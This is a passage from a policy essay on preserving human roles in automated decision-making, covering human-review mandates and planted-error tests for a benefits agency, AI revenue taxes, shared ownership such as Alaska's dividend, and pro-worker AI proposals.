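These requirements work better together. A workload limit gives reviewers time to check decisions, outside evidence helps them find mistakes, and planted errors test whether they catch them. Inspectors would need to choose the planted errors and the sample of cases themselves, because the agency has an interest in making both easy.

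The tests would also have to be large enough to give a reliable result. If inspectors planted 50 errors and reviewers caught 30, the estimated detection rate would be 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 74 per cent. A small employer might take a year to collect enough cases for a fair result, and a regulator who set the pass mark at 60 per cent would often pass or fail such an employer by chance.

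Planted errors test whether reviewers notice mistakes, but not whether they would refuse an improper order. An independent inspectorate could test this by sending reviewers a fictitious instruction to deny every claim from one district and counting how many objected, provided no real claimant lost money. Governments would have reason to resist such a test, and staff might resent it. Records of real disagreements, and of what later happened to the careers of those who disagreed, would be less precise but easier to collect.

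Even a well-designed mandate would have drawbacks. The 625 reviewers cost €30 million a year more than the 21, and they may add errors if the software makes better decisions than they do. One compromise is to let the software's result stand unless a reviewer gives reasons and a second reviewer agrees, as long as both can stop a whole category of decisions when they suspect abuse. This would prevent many careless overrides, but it would also make each refusal slower and require more courage, which is a serious problem if the mandate is meant to provide people who will refuse.

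### Taxes, shared ownership and technology that assists workers

Taxes on AI revenue could preserve people's income without requiring humans to take part in automated decisions. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government that pays most people's income gains economic leverage over them. Using the tax to subsidise human work would avoid some of this problem, because people would keep their skills and their roles in institutions. However, a government can end a subsidy as easily as a mandate, and ending the subsidy would save it money.

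Lawmakers would also have to define what a tax applies to. When almost every company uses AI, nearly all revenue is partly AI-generated, and a company could claim that its human staff produced the profitable part. A tax on profits or computing power would be simpler, but it would also fall on companies that use AI to help their workers.

Shared ownership gives people a claim on profits that doesn't depend on their wages. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-financed fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto, so the residents' claim depended on politicians. Individual shares in AI companies would be harder to cancel and could come with votes. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power through rapid technological change. Millidge's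 example is the English landed aristocracy, who were rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost influence to entrepreneurs.

The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson would instead change the kind of technology that companies build. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), they argue that AI could give workers better information and let them do more expert work, but that companies currently put too much effort into replacing workers. They point out that the American tax system favours equipment and software over employees, and propose taxing the two more equally. They also want more public funding for research on technology that complements workers, and expert advice to help the government choose such technology for schools and health care.

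If this works, companies keep people because people are useful, and no inspector has to check whether the work is real. That influence is more secure than influence created by a legal requirement. But it depends on there being tasks that people with AI do better than AI alone. The experiments on human review found such gains mainly where the person was already better than the software, and there will be fewer of those tasks as the software improves. Equal taxes would slow the replacement of a worker who costs slightly more than the software, but not of one who costs a hundred times as much.

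A government could start by changing what software it buys, without waiting for a new law or an international agreement. The benefits agency could buy software that gathers documents, finds missing evidence and points out contradictions, and leave the decision to a caseworker. If this cut the time per case from 48 minutes to 30, the agency would still need 625 caseworkers for its present caseload, and they would decide claims themselves rather than approve a system's decisions. Or the agency could keep all 1,000 caseworkers, who could then decide 16,000 claims a day and clear a backlog before it had to let anyone go.
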